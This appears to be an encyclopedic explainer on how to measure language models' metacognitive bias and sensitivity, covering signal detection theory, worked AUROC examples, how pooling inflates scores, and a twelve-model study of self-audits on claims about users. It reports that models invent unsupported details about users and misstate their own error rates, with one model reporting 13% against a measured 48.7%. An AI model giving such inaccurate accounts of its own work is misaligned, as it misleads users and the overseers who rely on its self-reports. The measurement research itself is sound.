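# Metacognitive bias and metacognitive sensitivity when language models grade their own claims

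## What are bias and sensitivity in a model's judgement of its own claims?

A large language model can review an answer it has just given and mark the claims that are wrong or unsupported. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested twelve models on this task. Most ranked their own outputs moderately well, but the models that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most such claims.

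Both findings can be true because a self-audit, in which a model grades claims it has just made, has two properties that can vary separately. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well the grades separate correct claims from wrong ones. Metacognitive bias is the model's tendency to grade itself leniently or strictly. For example, a model may almost always grade its wrong claims lower than its correct ones, but still grade so leniently that it flags far too few errors.

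The word "metacognitive" comes from psychology, where metacognition means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe metacognition as a loop in which a system judges how well it is doing, then changes what it does in response. Self-audits concern the judging step. Liu and colleagues also find no agreed definition among researchers on language models, who use the word for anything from a confidence rating to a prompt to reflect and revise.

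### Answering, and judging the answer

Psychologists separate the type-1 task, which is answering the question, from the type-2 task, which is judging whether one's own answer is right. For example, in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), three models decided whether a sentence's sentiment was positive or negative (type 1), then rated from 1 to 5 how likely that decision was to be right (type 2). Researchers score the type-1 response by whether it matches the sentence's actual sentiment, and the type-2 response by how well it reflects whether the type-1 response was right. A model can therefore make many mistakes and still do fairly well at type 2, if it gives its low ratings to the mistakes.

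The type-1 task in the twelve-model experiment was more open. Each model received three facts about a user and wrote something personal from them, such as a description of the user's apartment or a letter of recommendation. In a separate turn, the model listed every claim it had made about the user and graded each one. The type-2 question was whether the three facts supported the claim, which is slightly different from whether the claim was true. A guess that a software engineer has a minimalist apartment may be right, but Sun and colleagues would still count it as over-inference, their term for claims about a user that rest on stereotype or invention and go beyond what the user revealed. From here on, "wrong" covers unsupported claims as well as false ones, except where the difference matters.

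### What counts as a self-grade

The most familiar self-grade is a stated number, such as "80% sure" or 4 out of 5. Models tend to use only a few of the available numbers, so their grades rank claims less finely than the scale allows. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a finding that more than 78% of responses on a 0–100 scale fell on three round values. In one of Servajean and Servajean's tasks, Mistral-Medium-2508 used essentially two points of a five-point scale. The choice of scale may affect the result, and *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tests this by varying the scale and measuring metacognition on each version.

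A self-grade can also be a category label. Sun and colleagues gave their models four labels: Grounded (the claim restates what the user said), Reasonable (it goes one common-sense step further), Stereotype (it relies on assumptions about a group instead of evidence about the person) and Fabricated (it has no basis in the evidence). The last two count as over-inference, so a model flags a claim by labelling it Stereotype or Fabricated. Sun and colleagues describe the boundary between Reasonable and Stereotype as the finest in their scheme and the one where models make the most mistakes. Two models could agree about which claims are least well supported and still draw that boundary in different places.

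A yes-or-no grade is simpler still. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses this form and measures how often the model says yes when its answer was right and how often it says yes when its answer was wrong. Abstention is similar, except that the model expresses doubt by declining to answer. That leaves no answer to check, so an observer who wants to know whether the model was right to abstain has to get an answer from it some other way.

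Confidence can also be measured from the probability that the model gave its own words. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to each token. Cacioli averages the logarithms of these probabilities over an answer and treats the result as confidence. The researcher calculates this figure from the process that generated the answer, so it is not a self-report. Cacioli calls it a fluency measure, which reflects the quality of the answer but also the model's general habits of wording, so a correct answer with unusual phrasing could presumably score low. Servajean and Servajean caution that stated confidence and token probabilities need not be equivalent, and van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, write that the two do not measure the same thing. A result about one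 is at best weak evidence about the other.

The forms also differ in who sets the threshold, the amount of doubt at which a claim gets flagged. A model that answers yes or no has already applied its own threshold, so the observer sees two groups of claims but no ranking within either. If the model gives a number instead, the observer can rank the claims and try several thresholds afterwards.

### Ten claims, two thresholds

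Suppose two models each make ten claims, four of them wrong, and rank the claims in the same order of doubt. The models differ only in how doubtful a claim must be before they flag it.

| Claim, most doubted first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| Strict model | flag | flag | flag | flag | flag | flag | – | – | – | – |
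| Lenient model | flag | flag | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The strict model has a low threshold and flags six claims, so its reported error rate (the share of its own claims that it flags) is 60%. The lenient model flags two, so its reported rate is 20%. The measured error rate, which comes from an outside judge or an answer key, is 40% for both.

The two models have the same sensitivity. Pairing each of the four wrong claims with each of the six right ones gives 24 pairs, and in 20 of them both models are less confident in the wrong claim. That share, 0.83, is the type-2 AUROC, a common measure of sensitivity on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how a model ranks the claims by confidence, and both models rank them the same way.

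The thresholds change which mistakes the self-audit makes. The strict model flags three of the four wrong claims, but also three right ones. The lenient model flags no right claims but misses two wrong ones. Which is preferable depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm, and the ranking doesn't measure that. A model can also report the true error rate of exactly 40% without finding all its errors. If it flagged the top four claims, it would report the true rate while flagging one right claim and missing one wrong one.

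The two models are equally reliable, but someone who saw only the reported rates would think the lenient one was more reliable. Sun and colleagues suggest differences in strictness as a plausible reason for their result.

### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction between ability and threshold comes from signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s from statistical decision theory. The theory became a standard tool of psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception. In a typical experiment, an observer says on each trial whether a faint light was present. The observer's internal evidence is noisy. It tends to be stronger when the light is present, but the range of strengths overlaps with the range when the light is absent, so the observer needs a threshold, called the criterion, above which to say "present".

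Take evidence that averages 0 without the light and 1 with it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. An eager observer who says "present" whenever the evidence exceeds 0 will detect 84% of the lights and raise a false alarm on 50% of the empty trials. A cautious observer with a threshold of 1 will detect 50% and raise false alarms on 16%. If half of the trials contain a light, the eager observer reports one on 67% of trials and the cautious observer on 33%. The theory recovers their common ability from the hit rate *h* and the false-alarm rate *f*:

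*d′ = z(h) − z(f)*

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. The eager observer's d′ is 1 − 0 = 1, and the cautious observer's is 0 − (−1) = 1. The position of the threshold is *c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]*, which is −0.5 for the eager observer and +0.5 for the cautious one.

Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner applied signal detection theory to people's judgements of their own responses in 1959. *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models* (Barrett, Dienes and Seth, 2013) sets out the standard version. The observer decides as before but has two more thresholds, one on each side of the decision threshold, and feels confident only when the evidence lies beyond one of them. A type-2 hit is confidence in a correct response, and a type-2 false alarm is confidence in a wrong one. If the outer thresholds move inwards, the observer is confident more often, in both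 correct and wrong responses, even though the evidence has not improved.

Galvin and colleagues showed in 2003 why the formula for d′ fails to measure sensitivity when applied to type-2 hit and false-alarm rates. The formula assumes two bell curves of equal width, but the decision threshold cuts each of the original curves in two. Correct responses come from the larger pieces and errors from the tails, so neither set has the assumed shape. Barrett and colleagues calculated the type-2 version of d′ for many positions of the thresholds and found that it changes with them, which a pure measure of sensitivity should not do.

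In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) surveyed the available measures and set out the terms that much of the work on language models now uses. They warned that plain correlations between confidence and accuracy mix up bias and sensitivity. They gave the example of a person who rates every trial as low confidence out of shyness or humility. The correlation makes this person look unable to introspect, even though the ratings may only reflect a reluctance to claim success.

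### What writers mean by "bias"

The literature uses the term "bias" less consistently than "sensitivity". Fleming and Lau define metacognitive bias as the tendency to give high confidence ratings, all else being equal, and say that its simplest measure is the average rating or the share of high ratings. Cacioli likewise uses the word for the overall level of confidence. This is different from the everyday meaning, prejudice, though the two are easy to confuse in a study that also counts stereotypes.

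Other writers use "bias" to mean the gap between confidence and accuracy. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) compares average confidence with average accuracy. Its human participants put their own accuracy at 70% and overestimated it by 4% on average, far less than any language model of comparable accuracy did. Servajean and Servajean equate type-2 bias with calibration. Fleming and Lau themselves list "over- or underconfidence" and "calibration" as other names for metacognitive bias, which has probably added to the confusion. In signal detection theory itself, bias is the position of the threshold.

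Here "bias" means how strictly or leniently a model grades its claims, which for flags, labels and yes-or-no answers is set by the position of the threshold. The term is also used for average confidence and for overconfidence. The three often change together, since a model that becomes more lenient usually states higher confidence and so also becomes more overconfident, but they can differ in ordinary situations. If a model states 80% confidence in everything and gets 80% of easy questions right but 50% of hard ones, switching from easy to hard questions raises its overconfidence from zero to 30 percentage points while its average confidence stays the same. If a model raises its confidence in its safest claims from 85% to 99% and changes nothing else, its average confidence rises, but an observer who flags everything below 60% flags the same claims as before.

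The share of claims a model flags also depends on how many of them are doubtful, not just on its threshold. In the twelve-model experiment, the judge found over-inference in 27.0% of claims about a birthday gift and 57.8% of claims about the user's apartment. A model that kept the same threshold in both tasks should flag more claims in the apartment task, because more of them were doubtful. Fleming and Lau therefore include constant task performance in their definition of bias. A difference in reported error rates shows a difference in strictness only if the claims are about equally doubtful.

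Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination, another name for sensitivity, is the extent to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean give the example of a grader who assigns 100% confidence to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one, and so has perfect discrimination but terrible calibration. Measuring calibration also requires ratings that can be read as probabilities. A rating of 0.7 can be checked against how often such answers are right, but, as Fleming and Lau point out, a rating of "4" means little outside the experiment that produced it.

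### Performance and awareness

The measures do not depend on a model having an inner life, although words like "doubt" and "confidence" suggest one. Cacioli defines monitoring by whether some internal signal separates right answers from wrong ones, without requiring a second system that watches the first, and compares this to how researchers study metacognition in animals. Servajean and Servajean make no claim about whether their models actually monitor themselves or only mimic people who do. That question is in dispute, and Liu and colleagues report a view that apparent metacognition in language models is a by-product of patterns in the training text. Van Duijn and colleagues add that a system could in principle have metacognition as a working capacity without being conscious.

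Fleming and Lau had already argued that we can't safely infer awareness from metacognitive sensitivity in people. Someone with vivid hallucinations is plainly having experiences, but may repeatedly be confident and wrong, and so have low metacognitive sensitivity. Some patients with blindsight report seeing nothing but have a hunch that something is in front of them, which can raise their sensitivity above chance.

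## What did the twelve-model experiment find?

Sun and colleagues published an experiment on 5 August 2026 that compared the reported and measured error rates of twelve models. Models with higher reported error rates tended to have lower measured ones. The measured rates ranged from 35.1% to 48.7%, and the reported rates from 13.0% to 58.2%. However, the sample is small, and four of the models account for most of the pattern.

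### How the experiment worked

The experiment used 150 invented users, or personas. Each had a profile covering details such as job, hobbies and personality, and three facts the user had supposedly told the assistant. For example, Alex Chen's profile describes a 28-year-old software engineer who likes rock climbing, Italian cooking and science fiction, but the models learned only that Alex worked as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, had enjoyed climbing the previous weekend, and owned a cat that had knocked over some coffee. Fifty personas fit common stereotypes, fifty defied them (one is a kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights competitively), and fifty were neutral.

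Each model did six tasks for each persona, for a total of 900 responses per model. It wrote a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, planned a weekend in an unfamiliar city, chose a birthday gift for $100, described the user's home, and guessed what stressed the user most. The instructions were to be "specific and personalized". Three casual facts are little to go on for most of these subjects, so a model would often have had to guess or invent details to follow the instructions.

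For the self-audit, the model saw the three facts and its own response again, and gave each of its claims one of the four labels. Sun and colleagues give an example of each. "The user enjoys rock climbing" is Grounded if the user said that a climbing trip was amazing. The claim that the user might be a night owl is Reasonable if they have been watching anime until 4am. The claim that a software engineer's apartment has a modern and functional design is a Stereotype. The claim that the user wants a partner who shares their passion for adventure is Fabricated if they mentioned only climbing and a cat.

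The outside judge was Claude Opus 4.7, a language model that was not one of the twelve. It read the same responses, made its own list of claims and applied the same four labels. It labelled 143,616 claims, or about 13 per response. Only the three facts counted as evidence, not the user's request, so the judge would label "the user is planning a weekend trip" as Fabricated even when the user had asked for a weekend itinerary.

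The reported rate comes from the model's own list of claims, and the measured rate comes from the judge's list. The two lists don't contain exactly the same claims, so the rates can be compared only as overall shares, not claim by claim.

### How much the models over-inferred

The average measured rate was 41.6%. The task made more difference than the choice of model, as the averages across all twelve models show:

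| Task | Stereotype (%) | Fabricated (%) | Measured rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 19.8 | 38.0 | 57.8 |
| Letter of recommendation | 7.8 | 40.4 | 48.2 |
| Main source of stress | 9.1 | 30.7 | 39.8 |
| Weekend itinerary | 10.2 | 28.5 | 38.7 |
| Dating profile | 4.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Birthday gift | 8.8 | 18.3 | 27.0 |

The models could base a gift on an interest the user had mentioned, such as a chalk bag for a climber. They had no information about the user's home, and often relied instead on what they associated with the user's occupation. The letters contained fewer stereotypes but the most fabrication, probably because a convincing letter has to cite achievements. Some letters, for example, credited the user with mentoring junior colleagues, which none of the facts supported.

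The judge also found over-inference more often in claims about stereotypical users (44.8%) than in claims about counter-stereotypical ones (37.0%), and this was true for all twelve models. About two thirds of the difference came from the Stereotype label. This suggests that the models partly relied on group associations and used them less when the facts contradicted them.

Sun and colleagues also gave each model the same three facts and asked it directly to list everything it could reasonably infer about the user, mark each item as stated or inferred, and explain its reasoning. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these claims incorrect, depending on the model. On average, this was 38.6 percentage points below the over-inference rate in the writing tasks. They conclude that models can identify certain inferences as unwarranted when asked, but still make them when not asked.

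This comparison is weaker than it looks because the judge graded support and accuracy separately, and checked accuracy against the persona's full profile. If a model writes that the user's apartment has warm lighting and the profile doesn't mention lighting, the judge grades the claim's support as Fabricated but its accuracy as unverifiable, not incorrect. If the 0.7% to 4.6% refers to accuracy, as the word "incorrect" suggests, it excludes most of the claims included in the 41.6%.

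The direct question was also easier than the writing tasks. Models could list facts the user had stated, which they could hardly get wrong, and the request for reasonable inferences encouraged caution, while the writing tasks encouraged detail. For a fair comparison, the judge would need to grade both sets of claims for support. The self-audit better tests whether a model recognises its own unsupported claims, because it covers the claims the model made while writing.

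### What the models reported about themselves

The table lists the models from the lowest reported rate to the highest. The numbers in brackets are ranks, with 1 for the lowest rate.

| Model | Reported rate (%) | Measured rate (%) | Within-model AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 (1) | 48.7 (12) | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40 or less (2) | 45.1 (10) | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 40 or less (3) | 44.6 (9) | 0.75 |
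| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 40.8 (4) | 45.4 (11) | 0.78 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 41.1 (5) | 41.1 (6) | 0.76 |
| Claude-Opus-4-6 | 41.6 (6) | 35.4 (2) | 0.80 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 43.2 (7) | 35.1 (1) | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 45.4 (8) | 44.5 (8) | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4 (9) | 38.5 (4) | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 49.0 (10) | 37.6 (3) | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 49.6 (11) | 40.2 (5) | 0.77 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 58.2 (12) | 43.1 (7) | 0.81 |

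Sun and colleagues list the models in order of the gap between the two rates, and the entries "40 or less" are upper limits inferred from that order. The published correlation implies that GPT-4o-mini reported the lower rate of the two.

Seven of the twelve models reported more over-inference than the judge found, so the models did not generally grade themselves too favorably. Kimi-K2.5 overstated its rate the most, by 15.1 percentage points, and Qwen3-8B understated its rate the most, by 35.7 points.

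The last column gives the AUROC, which measures sensitivity. In this experiment it compares whole responses instead of single claims. It is the chance that a response with more over-inference than is typical for the model has a higher reported rate than a response with less. The values run from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B, slightly better than chance, to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus. The paper's text gives the number of models above 0.75 as nine, but its table has seven above 0.75 and one at exactly 0.75.

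Several models did well on one measure and badly on the other. Kimi-K2.5 overstated its rate by more than any other model but had the second-highest AUROC. GPT-5.4-nano flagged nearly half of its claims and had one of the lowest measured rates, but its self-audit was poor at identifying its worse responses. Gemini-3-flash reported exactly the rate the judge measured, but its AUROC was 0.76, so its ranking of which responses were worse still differed from the judge's fairly often.

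### How firm is the correlation?

Sun and colleagues compared the two rates with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the models' ranks. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then

*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]*

The rank correlation ρ is +1 if the two rates put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in reverse order. The squared differences in the table add up to 458, which gives ρ = −0.60. In 47 of the 66 possible pairs of models, the model with the lower reported rate had the higher measured rate.

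The paper uses a permutation test to check how unusual the correlation would be if the two rates were unrelated. The test shuffles the reported rates among the models many times, and about 4.4% of the shuffles produce a correlation at least as strong as the real one (p = 0.044), just below the conventional limit of 5%. The paper also uses a bootstrap to check how much the estimate depends on which models were included. The bootstrap repeatedly draws twelve models at random from the original twelve, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from −0.90 to +0.06, so the estimate depends a great deal on the choice of models, and the interval includes zero.

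Both calculations treat the twelve models as independent, but the models come from only seven families. Three are from OpenAI, and two each are from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. Models from one developer probably share training data and methods, so they may grade themselves in similar ways. When Sun and colleagues resampled whole families instead of single models, the interval ran from −0.87 to +0.14. The large number of claims makes each model's rate more precise, but the correlation still has only twelve data points.

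The correlation is fragile, as leaving out individual models shows. The following figures are recalculated from the published table and do not appear in the paper. Without Qwen3-8B, the correlation weakens from −0.60 to about −0.48. Without GPT-4o-mini as well, it is about −0.33, and the model with the lower reported rate has the higher measured rate in 27 of 45 pairs, not far from half. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 in either direction to pass the usual 5% test. Leaving out only Kimi-K2.5 instead strengthens the correlation to about −0.70.

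The negative correlation comes mainly from the top four rows of the table. Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and the two DeepSeek models had the four lowest reported rates and the four highest measured rates. Among the other eight models the correlation is about +0.29, so models that reported more over-inference tended, weakly, to produce more of it. Eight models are too few to establish that either, and a split chosen after seeing the results can easily make chance look like a pattern. The two groups are also barely separated on measured rate, with DeepSeek-v4-flash only 0.1 points above Qwen3.6-plus. Still, the data fit a difference between these four models and the rest better than a steady trend across all twelve.

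Differences between developers probably don't fully explain the inversion, because it also appears within model families. Among OpenAI's three models, GPT-5.4-nano reported the most over-inference and GPT-4o-mini the least, but their measured rates were in the opposite order. The order also reversed for the two Google models and the two Qwen models, but not for the two DeepSeek models. Models in one family can still differ in size and age, and either difference might affect both how a model writes and how it grades itself. For example, GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, while the version of GPT-5.5 in the experiment dates from June 2026.

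The experiment gives good reason not to assume that a model that reports a lower rate of unsupported claims makes fewer of them. Qwen3-8B alone is a counterexample, since it reported by far the lowest rate and had the highest measured rate. It would take many more models, from more families, to show that low reported rates generally go with more errors. Sun and colleagues describe the correlation as exploratory and not a precise estimate.

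### Related evidence

Nobody appears to have published a replication by early December 2026. Several other studies from 2026 have compared models' self-reports with their behavior, but on different tasks.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) shows a similar pattern across models. Six models received three short texts on happiness that students had written for extra credit in a community-college biology exam. Given the writers' ages and genders, the models had to match each text to its writer and state their confidence. Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right with an average confidence of 67%. DeepSeek V4 got 23% right, which is below the one third expected from guessing, and had the highest average confidence, 88%. The rank correlation between confidence and accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.54, which could easily be chance with only six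 models.

Within each model, though, the results were worse than in the twelve-model experiment. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the correlation was weak (0.12). Three models were more confident when they were wrong, and the other two showed no detectable relationship between confidence and accuracy. The material may have a lot to do with this, since there were only three texts and most models tended to attribute the 17-year-old's formal answer to an older writer. The paper calls this a small case study and warns against applying its accuracy figures to other topics.

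*VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of image interpretation in the life sciences, also supports the finding that self-grades are informative within a model. Nine models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. In seven of them, answers rated 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than those rated lower. The other two, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5, gave a 4 or 5 to more than 96% of their answers, which left too few low ratings for a comparison. However, no model got more than 30% of its high-confidence answers right.

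*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compares more models. The 25 models, from 17 developers, answered 300 questions about their own habits, such as how readily they refuse requests or add disclaimers. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same habits. The average correlation between the models' descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but the raters found it much more guarded than average. Leaving out any one developer's models didn't change the conclusions.

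Contreras found almost no correlation where Sun and colleagues found a negative one. If the true correlation is near zero, reported rates are of little use for comparing models, but if it is reliably negative, a low reported rate is a warning sign. The larger study can't show which is true of self-audits, because its questions were about models' general habits rather than errors in answers they had just given.

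## How well does a model rank its own errors, and what inflates the score?

The AUROCs in the twelve-model experiment ranged from 0.58 to 0.83, which Sun and colleagues call a moderate to strong signal. An AUROC compares a model's confidence in right answers with its confidence in wrong ones, and in most published figures the two answers in each comparison come from different questions. A model can therefore score well by stating less confidence on hard questions, even if it can't tell right from wrong answers to the same question.

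### Building the curve by hand

Suppose a model answers 30 questions, gets 20 right and 10 wrong, and rates its confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

| Confidence rating | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers with this rating or higher | Wrong answers with this rating or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 90% | 60% |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 100% | 100% |

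An observer who wants to accept some answers and check the rest can set the threshold at any of these ratings. Accepting only the 4s lets through 40% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Accepting the 3s as well lets through 70% and 30%. Each row gives one point on a graph, with the share of wrong answers accepted on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers accepted on the vertical axis. The type-2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve runs from the bottom left corner through these points, and the AUROC is the area under it. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the points would lie near the diagonal and the area would be about 0.5. If every right answer had a higher rating than every wrong one, the curve would go straight up the left side and along the top, and the area would be 1.

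Here the area consists of four vertical strips, one for each rating. The width of a strip is the share of wrong answers with that rating, and its average height is halfway between the heights of the curve at its two edges:

*0.1 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.75*

Counting pairs gives the same result. The 20 right and 10 wrong answers form 200 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 130 of them, the wrong answer has the higher rating in 30, and the two tie in 40. If a tie counts as half, the total is 150 out of 200, or 0.75. The methods agree because the average height of each strip is the share of right answers with a higher rating than the wrong answers in that strip, plus half the share with the same rating. In symbols, where *C* is confidence,

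*AUROC = P(C*<sub>right</sub> *> C*<sub>wrong</sub>*) + ½ P(C*<sub>right</sub> *= C*<sub>wrong</sub>*)*

The AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it would still be 0.75 if the model used 70%, 80%, 90% and 99% instead of 1 to 4. Fleming and Lau, in *How to measure metacognition*, therefore describe the measure as free of bias, meaning that a general tendency to give high ratings should not affect it. But it is affected by the model's accuracy, which complicates comparisons between models.

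### What does an AUROC of 0.80 look like?

A simple model makes the scale easier to interpret. Suppose the confidence scores of right answers and of wrong answers each follow a bell curve, with the same standard deviation, and the two averages are *s* standard deviations apart. The difference between a random right answer's score and a random wrong answer's score then has an average of *s* and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two scores add up. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

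*AUROC = Φ(s / √2)*

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A separation of 1.2 gives an AUROC of Φ(0.85), or 0.80, which still leaves a lot of overlap. An observer who put the threshold halfway between the two averages would accept 73% of the right answers and 27% of the wrong ones. The lowest and highest AUROCs in the twelve-model experiment, 0.58 and 0.83, correspond to separations of about 0.3 and 1.35.

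Real confidence scores rarely have this shape, so the formula is only a rough guide to what an AUROC means. Computing an AUROC from pairs doesn't require the formula.

### Ties and coarse scales

A change of scale can alter the AUROC if it merges different ratings. Suppose the model in the example could answer only "confident" or "not confident". The curve would then have a single point between its two ends, and the area under it would be half of (1 + the share of right answers rated "confident" − the share of wrong answers rated "confident"). If the model said "confident" wherever it would have given a 3 or 4, the AUROC would be 0.70. If it also said "confident" in place of a 2, the AUROC would be 0.65. The model's underlying ranking is the same in both cases, so on a coarse scale the model's strictness can change the AUROC, even though the measure is supposed to exclude it.

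*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* reports an AUROC based on continuous confidence scores alongside its yes-or-no results, partly because a small random fluctuation can change a model's answer when the model is close to the boundary between yes and no.

Many models produce ties even on a fine scale because they give nearly every answer the highest rating. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested small models that did this when asked for a number. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, but these values came from the 3–13% of ratings below the maximum. If a model gets 50 of 100 answers wrong and gives the maximum rating to every answer except six of the wrong ones, its AUROC is 0.56. All six low ratings correctly identify errors, but the ratings don't distinguish the other 44 wrong answers from the 50 correct ones.

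The same study found a correlation of 0.50 between a question's difficulty and the average confidence across models. The averaged ratings thus contained some information about which questions were hard, although each model's ratings alone contained little.

### What pooling does

Fleming and Lau assume that task difficulty is roughly constant, so that changes in confidence and accuracy come from noise inside the observer. A psychologist can keep difficulty constant by showing the same faint stimulus many times. AI benchmarks usually mix easy and hard questions and include each one only once.

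*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how pooling answers to different questions can inflate the AUROC. A model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each. It gives every answer to the easy question a confidence of 1, and nine are right. It gives every answer to the hard question a confidence of 0, and one is right. The AUROC for each question alone is 0.5, because all ten answers have the same confidence, but for all twenty answers together it is 0.9.

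The twenty answers form 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 18 of these pairs, both answers are to the same question, and all 18 are ties. In the other 82, the answers are to different questions. In 81 of those, the right answer is to the easy question and has the higher confidence. The AUROC is therefore 0.5 for the same-question pairs and 81/82, or 0.988, for the rest, and the overall figure is the weighted average:

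*0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90*

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula. If λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group, such as the same question or the same type of task, then

*pooled AUROC = λ × within-group AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-group AUROC*

In most datasets λ is small. With 100 equally difficult questions and the same number of answers to each, it is 0.01. With one answer per question it is zero, so the pooled AUROC compares only answers to different questions. A score that reflects only question difficulty can then look like knowledge of the model's own errors.

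*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports some of the highest AUROCs for stated confidence, 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet, on 99 trivia questions. Each AUROC is calculated by comparing right and wrong answers to different questions. The DeepSeek model was right 90.9% of the time, so its AUROC depends on only nine wrong answers. If the model's confidence in one of them had been the highest instead of the lowest, the AUROC would have dropped by about 0.11.

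A model can get a high between-group figure either by tracking question difficulty or by detecting its individual errors, since either can place right answers above wrong ones across questions. The within-group figure helps distinguish the two, because a score that depends only on the question is the same for every answer to that question, and so gets exactly 0.5.

### Evidence from repeated answers

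To measure the within-question part, researchers need several answers to each question, some right and some wrong. Zhou and colleagues collected these from five open-weight models on two sets of competition math problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. They calculated certainty from the probabilities the models gave to possible next tokens. One of their four measures was the gap between the log probabilities of the most likely and twentieth most likely tokens, averaged over the response.

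For this measure, the AUROC was 0.583 when both answers were to the same question and 0.801 when they were to different questions. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the different-question figure, because 99.05% of the pairs compared answers to different questions. The different-question figure was higher in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure. Someone who saw only the pooled 0.80 would greatly overestimate how well certainty can be used to pick out the right answer from several attempts at one problem.

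Part of the gap comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which add many different-question pairs but no same-question ones. Zhou and colleagues also measured how often the model was more accurate on the question with the higher average certainty. This figure was 0.740 for all questions and 0.666 for those the model got right only some of the time. The matching same-question figure, which gives each question equal weight, was 0.615, and the difference between 0.666 and 0.615 could be chance. So difficulty strongly affects the pooled figure, but the advantage of different-question comparisons is much less certain for questions of intermediate difficulty.

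The first 1,000 tokens of a response contained most of the information about how hard the question was, while information about whether the response was right appeared mainly near the end. Even certainty in the final answer alone reached only 0.633 for same-question pairs. Knowing the difficulty is still useful. Zhou and colleagues used early certainty to decide how many responses to generate for each question, and certainty near the end to weight the votes among them. Compared with generating 256 responses to every question and taking the most common answer, this slightly improved accuracy, from 78.71% to 79.54%, and used 82.4% fewer tokens.

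Bulut found an even larger gap with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Earlier work had reported that a probe could predict from the first few tokens whether a model would solve a mathematics problem. Bulut rebuilt one such probe with public data containing 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. After four tokens, the AUROC was 0.849 when attempts at different problems were pooled, close to the published result, but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem, no better than guessing. The same-problem figure comes from the 22 problems with enough variation in outcomes, which contained 94% of the failures.

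Probes fitted to single problems separated successful attempts from failed ones well on three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92. In two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning first. A probe trained to find differences within problems averaged only 0.556 at its best point.

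### Comparing with a question-only baseline

Even with only one answer per question, researchers can test how well a predictor does without access to the answer. Bulut ran this test on 192,315 public responses from DeepSeek-R1. The predictor scored each attempt using only the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. The AUROC was still 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that earlier papers reported for probes.

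Bulut also ran a preregistered test on two small models. A baseline that used the problem's topic, its official difficulty level, simple features of its wording and the name of the model scored 0.83 on held-out problems. Adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens of the response raised the score to 0.85. The interval for the improvement ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so the test found no clear benefit but was too small to rule out a moderate one.

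These results concern token probabilities and internal activations, and many of the measurements were taken before the model had reached an answer. A self-audit happens afterwards, when the model can reread what it wrote. The results show how misleading a pooled AUROC can be, but not how much of a self-audit's score comes from difficulty.

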